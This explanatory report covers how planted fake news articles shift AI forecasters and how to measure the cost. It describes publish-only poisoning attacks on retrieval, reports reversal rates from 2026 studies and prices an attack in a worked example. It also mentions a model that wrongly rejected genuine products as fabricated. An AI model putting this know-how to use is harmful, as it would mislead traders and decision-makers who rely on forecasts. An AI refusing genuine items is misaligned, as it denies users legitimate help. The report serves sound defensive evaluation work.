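# Measuring how cheaply planted content can shift an AI forecast

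## How AI forecasters read the news and how they are scored

An AI forecaster is a system built on a large language model that searches for evidence about a future event and returns a probability, or sometimes another number such as a stock return. Investment firms, prediction-market traders and researchers use these systems to forecast politics, economic releases, company results and sport. A language model's own knowledge stops at some date before its release, so the forecaster relies almost entirely on the articles it finds for information about recent events. Someone who publishes a fabricated or altered news item, called a planted article, may therefore be able to change the forecast. In experiments from 2026, one planted article was often enough to move a forecast from one side of 50% to the other. To interpret measurements of what this costs, readers need to know how these systems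 make forecasts and how those forecasts are judged.

### From a question to a probability

A forecast starts with a question and a resolution rule, which names the source that will settle the answer. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) give a typical case in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*. On 1 July 2026, the forecaster must estimate the probability that the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The Office for National Statistics release of 13 August settles the question. By 1 July the quarter is over but the official figure is not yet public, so the forecaster has to work from what has already been published.

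Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, use a five-step pipeline that they consider representative of deployed systems. The language model first writes five search queries. A search tool then compares these queries and the forecast question with the articles in a news index and returns the 20 closest matches from before the forecast date. The model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6; in the standard version, it drops articles rated below 4 and keeps at most ten. It condenses the remaining articles into bullet points. Finally, it reasons from those points to a probability five separate times, and the system reports the median.

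The second step matches articles to the query by dense retrieval, keyword search, or both. Dense retrieval converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, and picks the articles closest to the query. Keyword search ranks articles higher when they share the query's words, especially rare ones. Hybrid systems merge the two rankings, then use a second model to reorder the top results. These methods and the relevance rating that follows all look for text that bears on the question, but none of the five steps is designed to check whether a report is true.

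Systems repeat the final forecast because a language model gives a somewhat different answer each time, and averaging the answers removes some of that scatter. The choice between the mean and the median has little effect on accuracy, but it affects how easily the forecast can be manipulated. Suppose five runs return 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.90, the last because only that run found a startling article. The mean is 0.37 and the median is 0.25. An article can shift the mean by reaching a single run, but it has to reach most of the runs to shift the median far.

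Many newer systems follow these steps in a less rigid order. In agentic search, the model chooses what to look up, reads the results and searches again based on what it found.

### Two designs: the AIA Forecaster and the Grok system

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Bridgewater AIA Labs, the AI laboratory of the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents, each a separate run of a language model with its own search tool, research the question independently and each give a probability. A supervisor agent then reads their reasoning, identifies where they disagree and runs more searches to resolve the disagreements, for example by looking up how often events of this type happen. It proposes its own forecast and labels its confidence high, medium or low. Only a high-confidence forecast replaces the mean of the ten. The developers added this restriction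 after finding that a model simply asked to merge the forecasts gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than a plain average.

Language models give probabilities too close to 0.50, so the system's last step pushes each probability *p* away from 0.50 with the formula *p*^α / (*p*^α + (1 − *p*)^α), where α is √3. A forecast of 0.70 becomes 0.81. A forecast of 0.50 does not change, and no forecast crosses 0.50.

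xAI's Grok system is much simpler. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, xAI gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model the question and Grok's standard tools (a search of the social network X, web search and a Python interpreter), generated eight forecasts and averaged them. The published description mentions no supervisor and no final correction.

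*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tests attacks on reconstructions of both designs, built from the published descriptions. Stadie is also an author of the AIA report. Each agent or run may search up to six times and gets five passages per search, and the AIA supervisor may search three more times. The rebuilt systems search a fixed collection of news passages instead of the web, and the Grok version has neither X search nor code execution. The results therefore apply to the two designs, and only by extension to the companies' products.

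### The Brier score and the Brier Index

The standard measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, with an outcome of 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

- A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- The same forecast for an event that does not happen scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

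The forecaster's Brier score over these two questions is 0.34. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25. The Brier score is "strictly proper", meaning forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they actually hold.

Differences in Brier scores look tiny, so some benchmarks convert the scores to the Brier Index, 100(1 − √BS). A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one that always predicts 0.5 gets 50. Together, the two forecasts above score about 42.

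Alur and colleagues tested their system on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark. A single forecast by one agent scored 0.118, and the mean of ten scored 0.114. With the supervisor and the outward correction, the score fell to 0.108, or about 67 on the index. The median forecast of a panel of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.111 on the same questions.

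Both measures compare forecasts with what happened. They don't show how far a forecast would have moved if the search had returned one more article, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy leaves this unmeasured.

### Live benchmarks and backtests

A live benchmark asks about events that have not happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which poses 500 questions per round, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data. Half the questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and for these the forecasters see the platform's price from ten days before the forecast is due. Software generates the other half from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. Metaculus runs the other main live test, FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which bots compete against one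 another and against professional human forecasters. Metaculus counted 173 bots and 297 scored questions in the spring 2026 season.

Answers cannot leak into a live benchmark because they do not exist yet, but each question can take weeks or months to resolve.

Backtests avoid the wait by using questions whose outcomes are already known and having the forecaster answer as of a past date. The forecaster must then see only what was public at that date, which is hard to ensure. Alur and colleagues describe how an ordinary query such as "Google stock price analysis" can return a page that reveals the later price, even when the search is limited by date. They estimated that about 1.65% of their search results leaked later information, too few to change their scores noticeably.

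The stricter solution is a frozen archive, a fixed collection of documents published before the forecast date. Lu and Zhang dated each article by when a crawler captured it, because the articles' own dates ranged from 1995 to 2029. Wang and colleagues combined an archive of about 20.1 million news captures with live web search, and used a second model to screen every web page for information from after the forecast date. This withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages.

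The frozen archive also suits experiments with planted articles, because an experimenter can run the same question twice on archives that differ by a single document, and no fake news reaches the public. Zhang and Stadie did not test on the live web because that would have meant planting fabricated financial news there. Their test is less realistic as a result. Each of their archives holds between roughly 2,900 and 4,500 passages, so a planted article competes with far fewer passages for a place in the search results than it would on the web.

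### How good the forecasters are now

The latest FutureEval results show the best bots almost level with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the first four places, and a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points.

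ForecastBench gives similar results, though their meaning is more disputed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and by Dominus's figures for August it scored 76.6 on the Brier Index against their 75.6. The human forecasts in that comparison date from a single round in 2024. The institute lists this among its caveats, and *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' services, objects to it at greater length.

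ForecastBench scores also call for caution because the benchmark shows every forecaster the price. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who merely copied it would score 70.9 on the benchmark's difficulty-adjusted index. Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it once the analysis allowed for the number of tests.

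AI forecasters score lower when they can't see market prices. Wang and colleagues withheld prices from their agents, and the leading five reached 57 to 58 on the unadjusted index. On the 54 questions with a matching Polymarket price, they were about as accurate as the market, but on roughly a quarter of all the questions the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 0.5. Overall, the best AI forecasters are close in accuracy to the best human forecasters and to market prices, with no clear lead over either. That is accurate enough for people to rely on them, which makes them worth manipulating.

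Much of this accuracy comes from search. On 64 prediction markets that closed in August 2025, Alur and colleagues got a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is worse than always answering 0.5. Search improved all eight models that Wang and colleagues tested, and the gain closely tracked the number of pages a model read per question. Using more sources also seems to help. Metaculus' *FutureEval* notes that winning bots drew on about 1.7 distinct research sources on average and the others on one. An operator worried about planted articles therefore cannot switch search off without losing much of this accuracy, and narrowing the search is likely to reduce accuracy too.

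### Who can write to the index

The indexes behind these searches include almost anything that looks like news. Crawlers collect articles from tens of thousands of web domains without vetting them, as Lu and Zhang point out, and content farms already publish machine-written articles in bulk. Commercial search services are no more selective. Zhang and Stadie note that their indexes carry paid press-release wires, syndicated feeds and low-reputation outlets alongside major publishers. Fraud through such channels predates AI forecasters. In September 2021, a fake press release on a commercial newswire announced a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Litecoin's price rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story.

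Both 2026 studies test the kind of attack this openness makes possible, by a publish-only attacker. This attacker knows the forecasting question, wants to move the forecast in a particular direction and can publish text before the forecast date. The attacker has no access to the model or the search tool, never sees the queries and gets no feedback on whether an article worked. These requirements are modest for a question on a public prediction market, where anyone can read the wording. If an investment firm asked a question privately, the attacker would have to guess the wording, or at least the subject.

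Earlier research on poisoning the documents that language models retrieve mostly assumed a stronger attacker, who could tune a text against a known search tool, and a less subtle goal, such as forcing a particular wrong answer. A forecast is easier to attack because partial success counts. Someone betting on a prediction market may profit from shifting a forecast by 20 percentage points, even if it stays on the same side of 50%.

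Planted articles also differ from indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the model in a web page, for instance telling it which answer to give. Operators can look for such instructions because genuine news reports do not contain them. Each of Zhang and Stadie's planted articles reports an invented event in ordinary news prose, with no instructions or forecast. The forecaster revises its estimate in response, as its developers intended it to do with relevant news, so a system that ignores every hidden instruction may still be easy to shift with a false report.

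## How to define and measure the cost of shifting a forecast

Manipulation resistance is the amount of planted content needed to shift a forecast by a stated amount. To measure it, an experimenter runs the same questions with and without planted articles, compares the forecasts, and adds articles until the forecasts have shifted by that amount. Calculating the shift is simple, but working out how much of it the planted articles caused is harder, because forecasts also change without them.

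### Shift, reversal and exposure

The directional shift is the change in the forecast towards the side the attacker wants. Lu and Zhang define it as

Δp = s × (p₁ − p₀)

where p₀ is the clean forecast, p₁ is the forecast with planted articles present, and s is +1 if the attacker wants "yes" and −1 if the attacker wants "no". If the attacker wants "no" and the forecast falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the directional shift is +0.15. A negative value means the forecast moved away from the attacker's side.

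The reversal rate covers only the forecasts that opposed the attacker to begin with:

reversal rate = P(p₁ is on the attacker's side, given that p₀ was on the other side)

The reversal rate is the share of clean forecasts opposing the attacker that end on the attacker's side after content is planted. The two sides are above and below 0.5 for a probability, and above and below zero for a stock return. If 40 of 100 clean forecasts oppose the attacker and 30 of those 40 end on the attacker's side, the reversal rate is 75%. This rate matters most to people who act on which side a forecast falls, such as a trader who buys whenever the system predicts a rise.

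Reversal is a crude measure because it counts a move from 0.49 to 0.51 as a success and a move from 0.10 to 0.45 as a failure. A set of questions with many forecasts near 0.5 can show a high reversal rate even if the shifts are tiny. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) planted web pages to make AI search tools recommend particular products. In their most elaborate attack, 15% of the attempts that failed to win a recommendation still moved the answer by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A yes-or-no success rate misses these partial shifts, so a test should report the directional shift alongside the reversal rate.

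Exposure is the share of runs in which a planted article enters the text the forecaster reads. Zhang and Stadie count an article only if it remains after any filtering. In a system with several agents, the experimenter also has to specify how many of them must read the article for a run to count. If one is enough, an article that reaches one agent out of ten gives the same exposure as one that reaches all ten, though it will usually have less effect on the average forecast.

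Experimenters can control exposure to a planted article or leave it to the system. In a forced placement test, they put the article directly into the text the forecaster reads, so exposure is 100%. In an own retrieval test, they add the article to the archive, where the forecaster may or may not find it. Both tests measure how far the article shifts the forecast once the forecaster has read it, but own retrieval also measures how often the forecaster reads it.

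A simple formula connects the two:

end-to-end reversal = e × r₁ + (1 − e) × r₀

Here e is exposure, r₁ is the reversal rate when the forecaster reads the article, and r₀ is the rate when it does not. Some forecasts change sides between runs by chance, so r₀ can be above zero. In one of Zhang and Stadie's setups, e was about 0.15, r₁ was 0.76 and r₀ was 0.20, which gives an end-to-end rate of about 28%. Most of those reversals would have happened without the attack. The article caused e × (r₁ − r₀), or about 8 percentage points.

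The formula is exact only if all three numbers come from the same runs, in which the forecaster does its own retrieval, and only if e is the exposure among forecasts that opposed the attacker. If r₁ comes from a forced placement test instead, the result is an approximation. The experimenter may have put the article at the top of the page when a real search would have ranked it fifth, and forecasts may be unusually easy or hard to shift on the questions where a search finds the article.

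Separating e from r₁ is useful because they call for different remedies. An operator can lower e by changing the search, but r₁ depends on how the model weighs what it reads. Two systems can have the same end-to-end rate even if one seldom finds the article and the other finds it but often doesn't change its forecast.

### The cost curve

A cost curve plots the shift, or the reversal rate, against the number of planted articles or the money spent. If S(k) is the mean directional shift with k planted articles, the cost of a shift of size δ is the inverse of the curve:

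k\*(δ) = the smallest k for which S(k) ≥ δ

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, use the same construction for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce text its developers trained it to refuse. They plot the success rate against the computing work an attack needs, and report the least work at which half the attempts succeed. In their example, one model is jailbroken on the first request and another on the tenth. Both have a success rate of 100% over ten attempts, although the second takes ten times as much work to break.

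Ehghaghi and colleagues set an attack's cost to infinity if it never reaches the threshold. For planted articles, it is safer to report the cost as more than the largest number tested, such as "more than 10", because an attack that fails with ten articles might succeed with eleven.

The curve also needs a rule for what counts as the next article. It could be a paraphrase of the first, a report of the same invented event from another angle, or an article from an apparently independent source. Chen and colleagues found on one model that going from one to three distinct sources raised an attack's success rate from 39% to 77%, while repeating a single source made almost no difference. Two tests that each used three articles may therefore have measured quite different things.

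Noise can produce a false answer too. In one of Zhang and Stadie's tests, the reversal rate rose from 28% with one article to 36% with two, then fell to 29% with four and with eight. With a threshold of 35%, the definition would give a cost of two articles, but the rise to 36% is well within the margin of error. An experimenter can guard against this by fitting a curve that cannot fall, which here would replace the last three values with their average of about 31%. A stricter rule is to require the lower end of the confidence interval to reach the threshold, not just the estimate.

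### From articles to money

To turn the number of articles into a price, add the fixed cost to the cost of each article:

cost = F + n × (w + m), with n = k\*(δ) / q

F covers the attacker's one-time costs, such as setting up a website. Writing an article costs w, and placing it costs m. q is the share of published articles that the index picks up before the forecast date. Lu and Zhang added their articles directly to the archive, and they note that an attack on the real web would face indexing delays and missed crawls, which raise the number of articles needed. An attacker who needs three articles in the index and expects half to get in has to publish six.

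Publishing six articles produces three successes only on average, so an attacker who wants to be fairly sure of three has to publish more. Extra articles help only if they succeed or fail independently. If they are all on one website that the crawler never visits, publishing twice as many there doesn't help.

In an own-retrieval test, k counts articles in the archive, so the curve already includes the competition for a place in the search results, and q covers only the step from publication to the archive. In a forced-placement test, k counts articles the forecaster has already read, so a price based on k leaves out the cost of articles that no search would have returned.

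The cost of a shift should be reported along with how long the shift lasts. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) measured duration in prediction markets, where a manipulator trades instead of publishing. For *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, they made randomly chosen trades that shifted the price in 817 markets, then recorded prices every hour. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. An experimenter could test an AI forecaster similarly by repeating the question on later dates, as genuine news accumulates around the planted article. A shift that lasts an afternoon may be enough for a trader, but someone trying to influence a policy decision may need it to last for weeks.

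### Probability points and log-odds

Suppose one attack moves a forecast from 0.15 to 0.85 and another moves one from 0.45 to 0.55. In probability points the shifts are 0.70 and 0.10, so the first is seven times as large. The alternative is to measure shifts in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The first attack multiplies the odds by about 32 and the second by about 1.5, so the shifts are about 3.5 and 0.4 in log-odds. On this scale, the first shift is nearly nine times as large.

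The same attack ranks first on both scales in that example, but the rankings can differ near 0 and 1. A move from 0.01 to 0.06 is half as large in probability points as the move from 0.45 to 0.55, but it is over four times as large in log-odds because it multiplies the odds by more than six. A benchmark will therefore favour questions that start near the middle if it ranks attacks in points, and long shots if it ranks them in log-odds.

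Percentage points are better for measuring the profit from moving a prediction market's price, because a contract pays a fixed amount if the event happens, which makes the profit proportional to the change in points. Log-odds are better for judging how strongly the forecaster responded to the article, because under Bayes' rule a given report adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever the forecast started. Thresholds in this field are usually in points, since they are easier to understand. Readers can convert these thresholds to log-odds if the starting forecasts are also published.

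Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, and some models give those answers often. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), a DeepSeek model forecasting whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. The usual fix is to limit forecasts to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99, but the choice of limits then affects the result. A move from 0 to 0.50 multiplies the odds by 99 if the lower limit is 0.01 and by 999 if it is 0.001.

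Percentage points also measure influence poorly at the ends of the scale. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) observes that a model that already answers 100% has no room to move up, so a test cannot show whether further supporting information influenced it. An attacker trying to push the forecast up will seem to fail even if the model fully accepted the planted content.

### How far a forecaster should move

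An ideal forecaster would ignore planted articles if it could recognise them. If it cannot, ignoring them means also ignoring genuine reports that look the same.

Bayes' rule gives the correct amount of movement:

odds after the report = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the report if the event will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event will not happen. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the forecast gives a probability of 0.20 that a company will announce a merger this month. If the merger is coming, a report of advanced talks appears with probability 0.9. If it is not, the probability is 0.02, because journalists sometimes get things wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.02 = 45. Multiplying the initial odds of 0.25 by 45 gives 11.25, so the forecast should rise to about 0.92.

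If people plant stories of this kind often enough to raise the 0.02 to 0.10, the likelihood ratio falls to 9, and the same report should move the forecast only to about 0.69. (Planting also raises the 0.9, but too little to matter.) The forecast should still rise by about 0.49, even when the report happens to be fake. A forecaster that goes to 0.92 is not accounting for planted stories, and one that stays at 0.20 is ignoring useful evidence.

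The same reasoning applies to the shape of the cost curve. A second report from an independent source would multiply the odds again, but one that merely repeats the first should add little. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which describes a forecaster that updates its log-odds one piece of evidence at a time, warns that multiplying the ratios of dependent reports counts the same evidence more than once. A sound forecaster's curve should therefore flatten quickly when all the planted articles share an origin that the forecaster could detect.

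In practice nobody knows these probabilities, so researchers need another reference. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) used human forecasters. For 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item from Metaculus, it compared how far each model's forecast moved with how far the crowd's had moved. It used the crowd rather than the eventual outcome because a forecaster can be right to move only a little towards something that later happens. The models, all small and open, moved much less than the crowd. In a test that used only planted articles, such small changes would look like resistance. The crowd can't be the reference for a planted article, since it never read one, but comparison with the crowd can show whether a forecaster that resists planted articles still responds to real news.

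Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed a planted product in their main test, but it was also too cautious about genuine products. When they asked it about add-ons for a real software tool, with nothing planted, it rejected the tool or its add-ons as fabricated or unsafe in eight of ten cases. A measure of manipulation resistance therefore needs to be paired with a measure of how the forecaster responds to genuine articles.

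### Four controls

The first control is a clean re-run, in which the experimenter asks the same questions twice with nothing planted. The change between the runs is the noise floor. If a forecaster's answers to a question scatter evenly around 0.5 and the attacker wants "yes", half the clean runs will land below 0.5 and count as opposing the attacker. Half of those will land above 0.5 on the next run, so the measured reversal rate will be 50% even without an attack.

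Directional shift is less prone to this if the experimenter fixes the attacker's side in advance, because random movements up and down then cancel out. They don't cancel if the experimenter chooses the side opposite the clean forecast. A clean forecast that was unusually low by chance will tend to be higher next time, and that rise counts as a shift towards the attacker. Zhang and Stadie fixed the side for every question beforehand. Lu and Zhang fixed it for some attacks and aimed others against the clean forecast. For the latter, subtracting the shift in a control with the same clean baseline and the same sides removes the bias.

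The noise floor has to be measured for each model, because a floor taken from one model can miss large jumps in another's forecasts. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* found that repeated runs typically moved a forecast by about 2 percentage points for every model tested. However, the DeepSeek model's forecast jumped between 0 and 100% on 21% of the trials that the researchers ran six times.

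Next comes the neutral placebo, an article on the same topic that favours neither side. It guards against mistaking the effect of any new document for the effect of the planted claim. Lu and Zhang needed it because their small models gave higher probabilities the more documents they read, whatever the documents contained. Without the correction, attacks towards "yes" look stronger than they are and attacks towards "no" look weaker. The corrected figure is

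net shift = directional shift with planted articles − directional shift with neutral articles

The planted and placebo sets should contain the same number of articles, because subtracting the effect of five placebo articles from that of one planted article removes too much. They should also match in style. Jhang gave 15 model configurations the same everyday facts in two wordings, and 13 of them moved 2 to 9 points less when the fact began with "Someone said that". If the planted article states its claims flatly and the placebo often uses "reportedly", part of the difference between their effects comes from the wording.

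The third control puts a genuine article where the planted one was. Zhang and Stadie used one from the same weeks that the system had not already found. This control measures how much the forecast changes when a new, ordinary article appears at the top of the page. It also accounts for the article that gets dropped, because their forced placement tests kept the text at five passages. Dropping an article can change the forecast considerably. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed single real articles from the text given to a forecasting model, and the forecast changed by more than 0.05 in 460 of 1,303 cases. Each forecast was an average of three answers, so some of these changes are probably noise, but not all of them.

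A genuine article has no attacker behind it, so there is no reversal rate to compute. Zhang and Stadie therefore count how often the decision changes in any direction, for both planted and genuine articles. However, someone wrote the planted article to settle the question, whereas a genuine article picked from the archive may barely touch on it. A larger effect from the planted article therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster gives more weight to fakes. Showing that would require genuine articles that are just as decisive.

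The last control is a set of questions unrelated to the planted articles. Zhang and Stadie's design includes 24 questions about companies that no planted article mentions. If these forecasts also shift, something other than the planted claim is affecting them. The model's provider may have updated it between the two sets of runs, or the archive may have changed when the experimenter rebuilt it. The planted articles might also be making all the forecasts more pessimistic, which would be a real effect of the attack but not the one the test was meant to measure.

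### Uncertainty, and forecasts that never move

Eight runs on each of 50 questions produce 400 results, which are not independent because runs on the same question share its wording, planted article and background news. Zhang and Stadie therefore draw whole questions at random, with repeats, keep all the runs for each one drawn, recompute the result, and do this many times to see how much it varies. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does the same, and its documentation warns that treating repeated runs as independent makes the error look smaller than it is.

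*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives a formula for tests of computer code that carries over to forecasts. With N questions and R runs on each,

variance of the average = (B + W / R) / N

where B is the variance between questions and W is the average variance between runs on the same question. Suppose shifts differ between questions with a standard deviation of 0.20 and between runs with one of 0.10. With 50 questions and eight runs each, the standard error of the mean shift is about 0.029. Treating the 400 results as independent would give 0.011. Running each question forever would only bring the error down to 0.028, while a single run on each of 100 questions gives 0.022. More questions usually help more than more runs.

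Comparing the forecasts for each question with and without the planted content, and then averaging the differences, also makes the estimate more precise, because it removes the large differences between questions that have nothing to do with the attack. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same approach for comparing models.

Some forecasts will not move by the stated amount at any tested k. Leaving them out makes the forecaster look easier to manipulate than it is, because the average then covers only the forecasts that did move that much. Entering them at the highest tested k has the same effect, since their true cost is higher. The median across all questions avoids this problem. If more than half the forecasts move by the stated amount, the median cost is known, however high the remaining costs are. Otherwise, it can only be reported as "more than" the highest tested k.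 The share of forecasts that never moved by the stated amount should appear next to the median.

When a test finds that planted articles did not move a forecast, it also needs a check that it could have detected movement. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, adapts such a check from laboratory practice for tests of whether a model's behaviour has changed. Kaplan compares the model with itself, applies changes of known strength to see whether the test detects them, and, when the test finds nothing, states how large a change it could have missed. For a forecaster, the change of known strength could be a genuine official announcement that settles the question. If the forecast does not respond to the announcement either, the test has not shown resistance to planted articles.

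### Why the measured cost is an upper bound

If an experimenter shifts a forecast by 0.10 with five articles, five articles are enough, but a more skilled attacker might need only two. The cost measured with any particular attacker is therefore at most an upper bound on the true cost, which is the cost for the best possible attacker under the same rules. A weak attacker's failure puts no finite limit on the cost and is no evidence that the cost is high.

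Both main tests used attacks that could have been stronger. Lu and Zhang wrote their articles with a small model that sometimes made mistakes with dates, such as giving a team's record for a season that had not started, and they note that this lowers their estimates of the attack's strength. Zhang and Stadie did not tune their articles to get past the defences they tested. Experience with jailbreaks suggests that such tuning matters. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and others, who got past 12 published defences more than 90% of the time by designing attacks for each one, although the defences' developers had reported failure rates near zero.

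The measured cost is an upper bound only in the sense that a more skilled attacker might need less. Other simplifications push it below the real cost. Chen and colleagues assumed that the planted pages would appear in the search results, but on the real web, getting them there would add to an attacker's cost. Using a small archive also lowers the measured cost, because the planted articles compete with fewer others. If five articles are enough to shift the forecast in such a test, five is an upper bound for that archive, but the number on the open web could be higher or lower.

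### A worked example

In this invented example, an experimenter wants to know how many planted articles it takes to shift a forecast by 0.10. The experimenter tests five questions with one, two and three planted articles in the archive, and runs each question three times in every condition.

On question A, the attacker wants "yes". The clean runs give 0.28, 0.30 and 0.32, with a mean of 0.30. With three planted articles, the runs give 0.41, 0.46 and 0.51, with a mean of 0.46, so the directional shift is +0.16. With three neutral articles, the mean is 0.33, a shift of +0.03. Subtracting this from the directional shift leaves a net shift of 0.13.

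On question C the attacker wants "no". Three planted articles lower the mean from 0.60 to 0.52, a directional shift of +0.08. Three neutral articles raise it to 0.63, which is −0.03 in the attacker's direction. The net shift is 0.08 − (−0.03) = 0.11. The same steps for every question give:

| Question | Attacker wants | Net shift, 1 article | Net shift, 2 articles | Net shift, 3 articles | Articles needed for 0.10 |
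|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 3 |
| B | yes | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 1 |
| C | no | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 3 |
| D | no | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 2 |
| E | yes | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | more than 3 |
| Mean | | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 | |

The mean shift first passes 0.10 at three articles, and the median number of articles needed to shift a question that far is also three. Averaging only the four questions that moved would have given 2.25 articles. Resampling the five questions gives a range of about 0.06 to 0.18 for the mean shift at three articles. That range extends below 0.10, so a real test would need more questions to give a reliable answer.

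In this example, the attacker pays $200 to set up a website, $5 to write each article and $95 to place it. Half the published articles reach the index in time, so getting three into the index takes six on average, at a cost of $200 + 6 × $100 = $800. But with six articles, the chance that at least three get in is only about two in three. For a 90% chance, the attacker has to publish nine, which costs $1,100.

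## A test on small open models with a corpus of 17 million articles

In *The Corroboration Illusion* (September 2026), Lu and Zhang measured how the number of planted articles affected AI forecasts on 500 real questions. They report that one planted article reversed 56% of the forecasts that opposed the attacker, and that ten reversed 89%. The forecasters had to find the planted articles themselves among 17.4 million genuine ones. But the forecasters used small models and performed badly even without an attack, so the results may not carry over to better systems.

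### Questions, archive and forecasters

The questions come from ForecastBench rounds between July 2024 and August 2025. Lu and Zhang took yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, removed repeats and drew 500 at random from the 734 that remained. The sample has 334 questions from Polymarket, 89 from the prediction market Manifold, 57 from Metaculus and 20 from the forecasting platform INFER. About 15% resolved "yes".

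The archive is a subset of Common Crawl News, a public collection of pages that a crawler gathers from news sites. It contains English-language articles from June 2024 to September 2025. For each question, the search returned 20 articles from those the crawler had captured in the 60 days before the forecast date. If captures were spread evenly, that window held about two million articles.

All three forecasters use Lu and Zhang's five-step pipeline, which follows the system that Halawi, Zhang and colleagues built around the much larger GPT-4 in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). Two run Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. One of these uses standard instructions, and the other uses instructions meant to improve its calibration. The third forecaster runs Hermes 3, an eight-billion-parameter model based on Meta's Llama 3.1. Running one forecaster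 on all 500 questions took about two and a half hours on a single graphics processor, so other researchers could repeat the test cheaply.

A small language model wrote the planted articles, each 350 to 500 words long. The articles reported developments that favoured one answer, but the model was instructed not to claim that the question had already resolved. Lu and Zhang added the articles to the archive and left the forecaster to retrieve them itself, so this is an own-retrieval test.

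### From one article to ten

When the attacker wanted "yes", one planted article reversed 56% of eligible forecasts on the standard Qwen forecaster. Three articles reversed 70%, five reversed 74% and ten reversed 89%. The mean directional shift was +0.13 with one article and +0.27 with ten, so the first article moved the forecast about as far as the next nine. On these figures, one article is enough for an average shift of 0.10, and ten are enough for 0.25.

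The forecaster rates articles for relevance and keeps at most ten, so ten planted articles can push out every genuine one. Part of the rise from 74% to 89% may therefore have come from the later articles displacing evidence on the other side, as well as adding reports.

Some of the reversals are noise. In Lu and Zhang's test, about 12% of eligible forecasts changed sides with nothing planted. Zhang and Stadie measured a similar 17% for stock forecasts. Subtracting Lu and Zhang's 12% leaves about 44 percentage points for one planted article and 77 for ten.

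The forecaster's search found the planted article in 84% of runs. If the forecaster read the article in all of those runs and reversed at the 12% floor in the others, about 64% of eligible forecasts reversed after it read the article. The true figure would be higher if the relevance filter dropped some of the articles the search found. On either assumption, the search rarely missed the article, so most of the remaining resistance came from the model's response to it.

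That retrieval rate is surprisingly high for an archive of this size. Zhang and Stadie also tested a forecaster that searched by dense retrieval, and it found the planted article in only about 2% of runs, although their archives held a few thousand passages each. Their forecaster read five passages per question, whereas Lu and Zhang's search returned 20 articles. Zhang and Stadie's questions in that test were also about stocks, so the search could return many genuine reports on the same company instead of the planted article. There are fewer such reports about a minor cryptocurrency or a poker championship. The amount of genuine news on the question's exact subject probably matters more than the total size of the archive.

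With the number of planted articles fixed at five, forecasts moved further when the best-placed one ranked higher in the search results, when its text was closer to the question, and when planted articles made up a larger share of the articles the forecaster kept. These three patterns are hard to separate. Dense retrieval ranks articles by similarity, so the first two are nearly the same measurement. All three could also reflect a shortage of genuine coverage, which lets a planted article rank higher and fill more of the text, and leaves the forecaster with less reason to doubt it. Lu and Zhang controlled the number of articles, but the search and the filter determined rank and share. The results therefore don't show how much a forecast would move if only the rank changed.

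When Lu and Zhang planted five articles against the side the clean forecast had taken, they reversed 69% to 73% of forecasts, depending on which of the three forecasters they attacked. The publisher named on the articles made no measurable difference.

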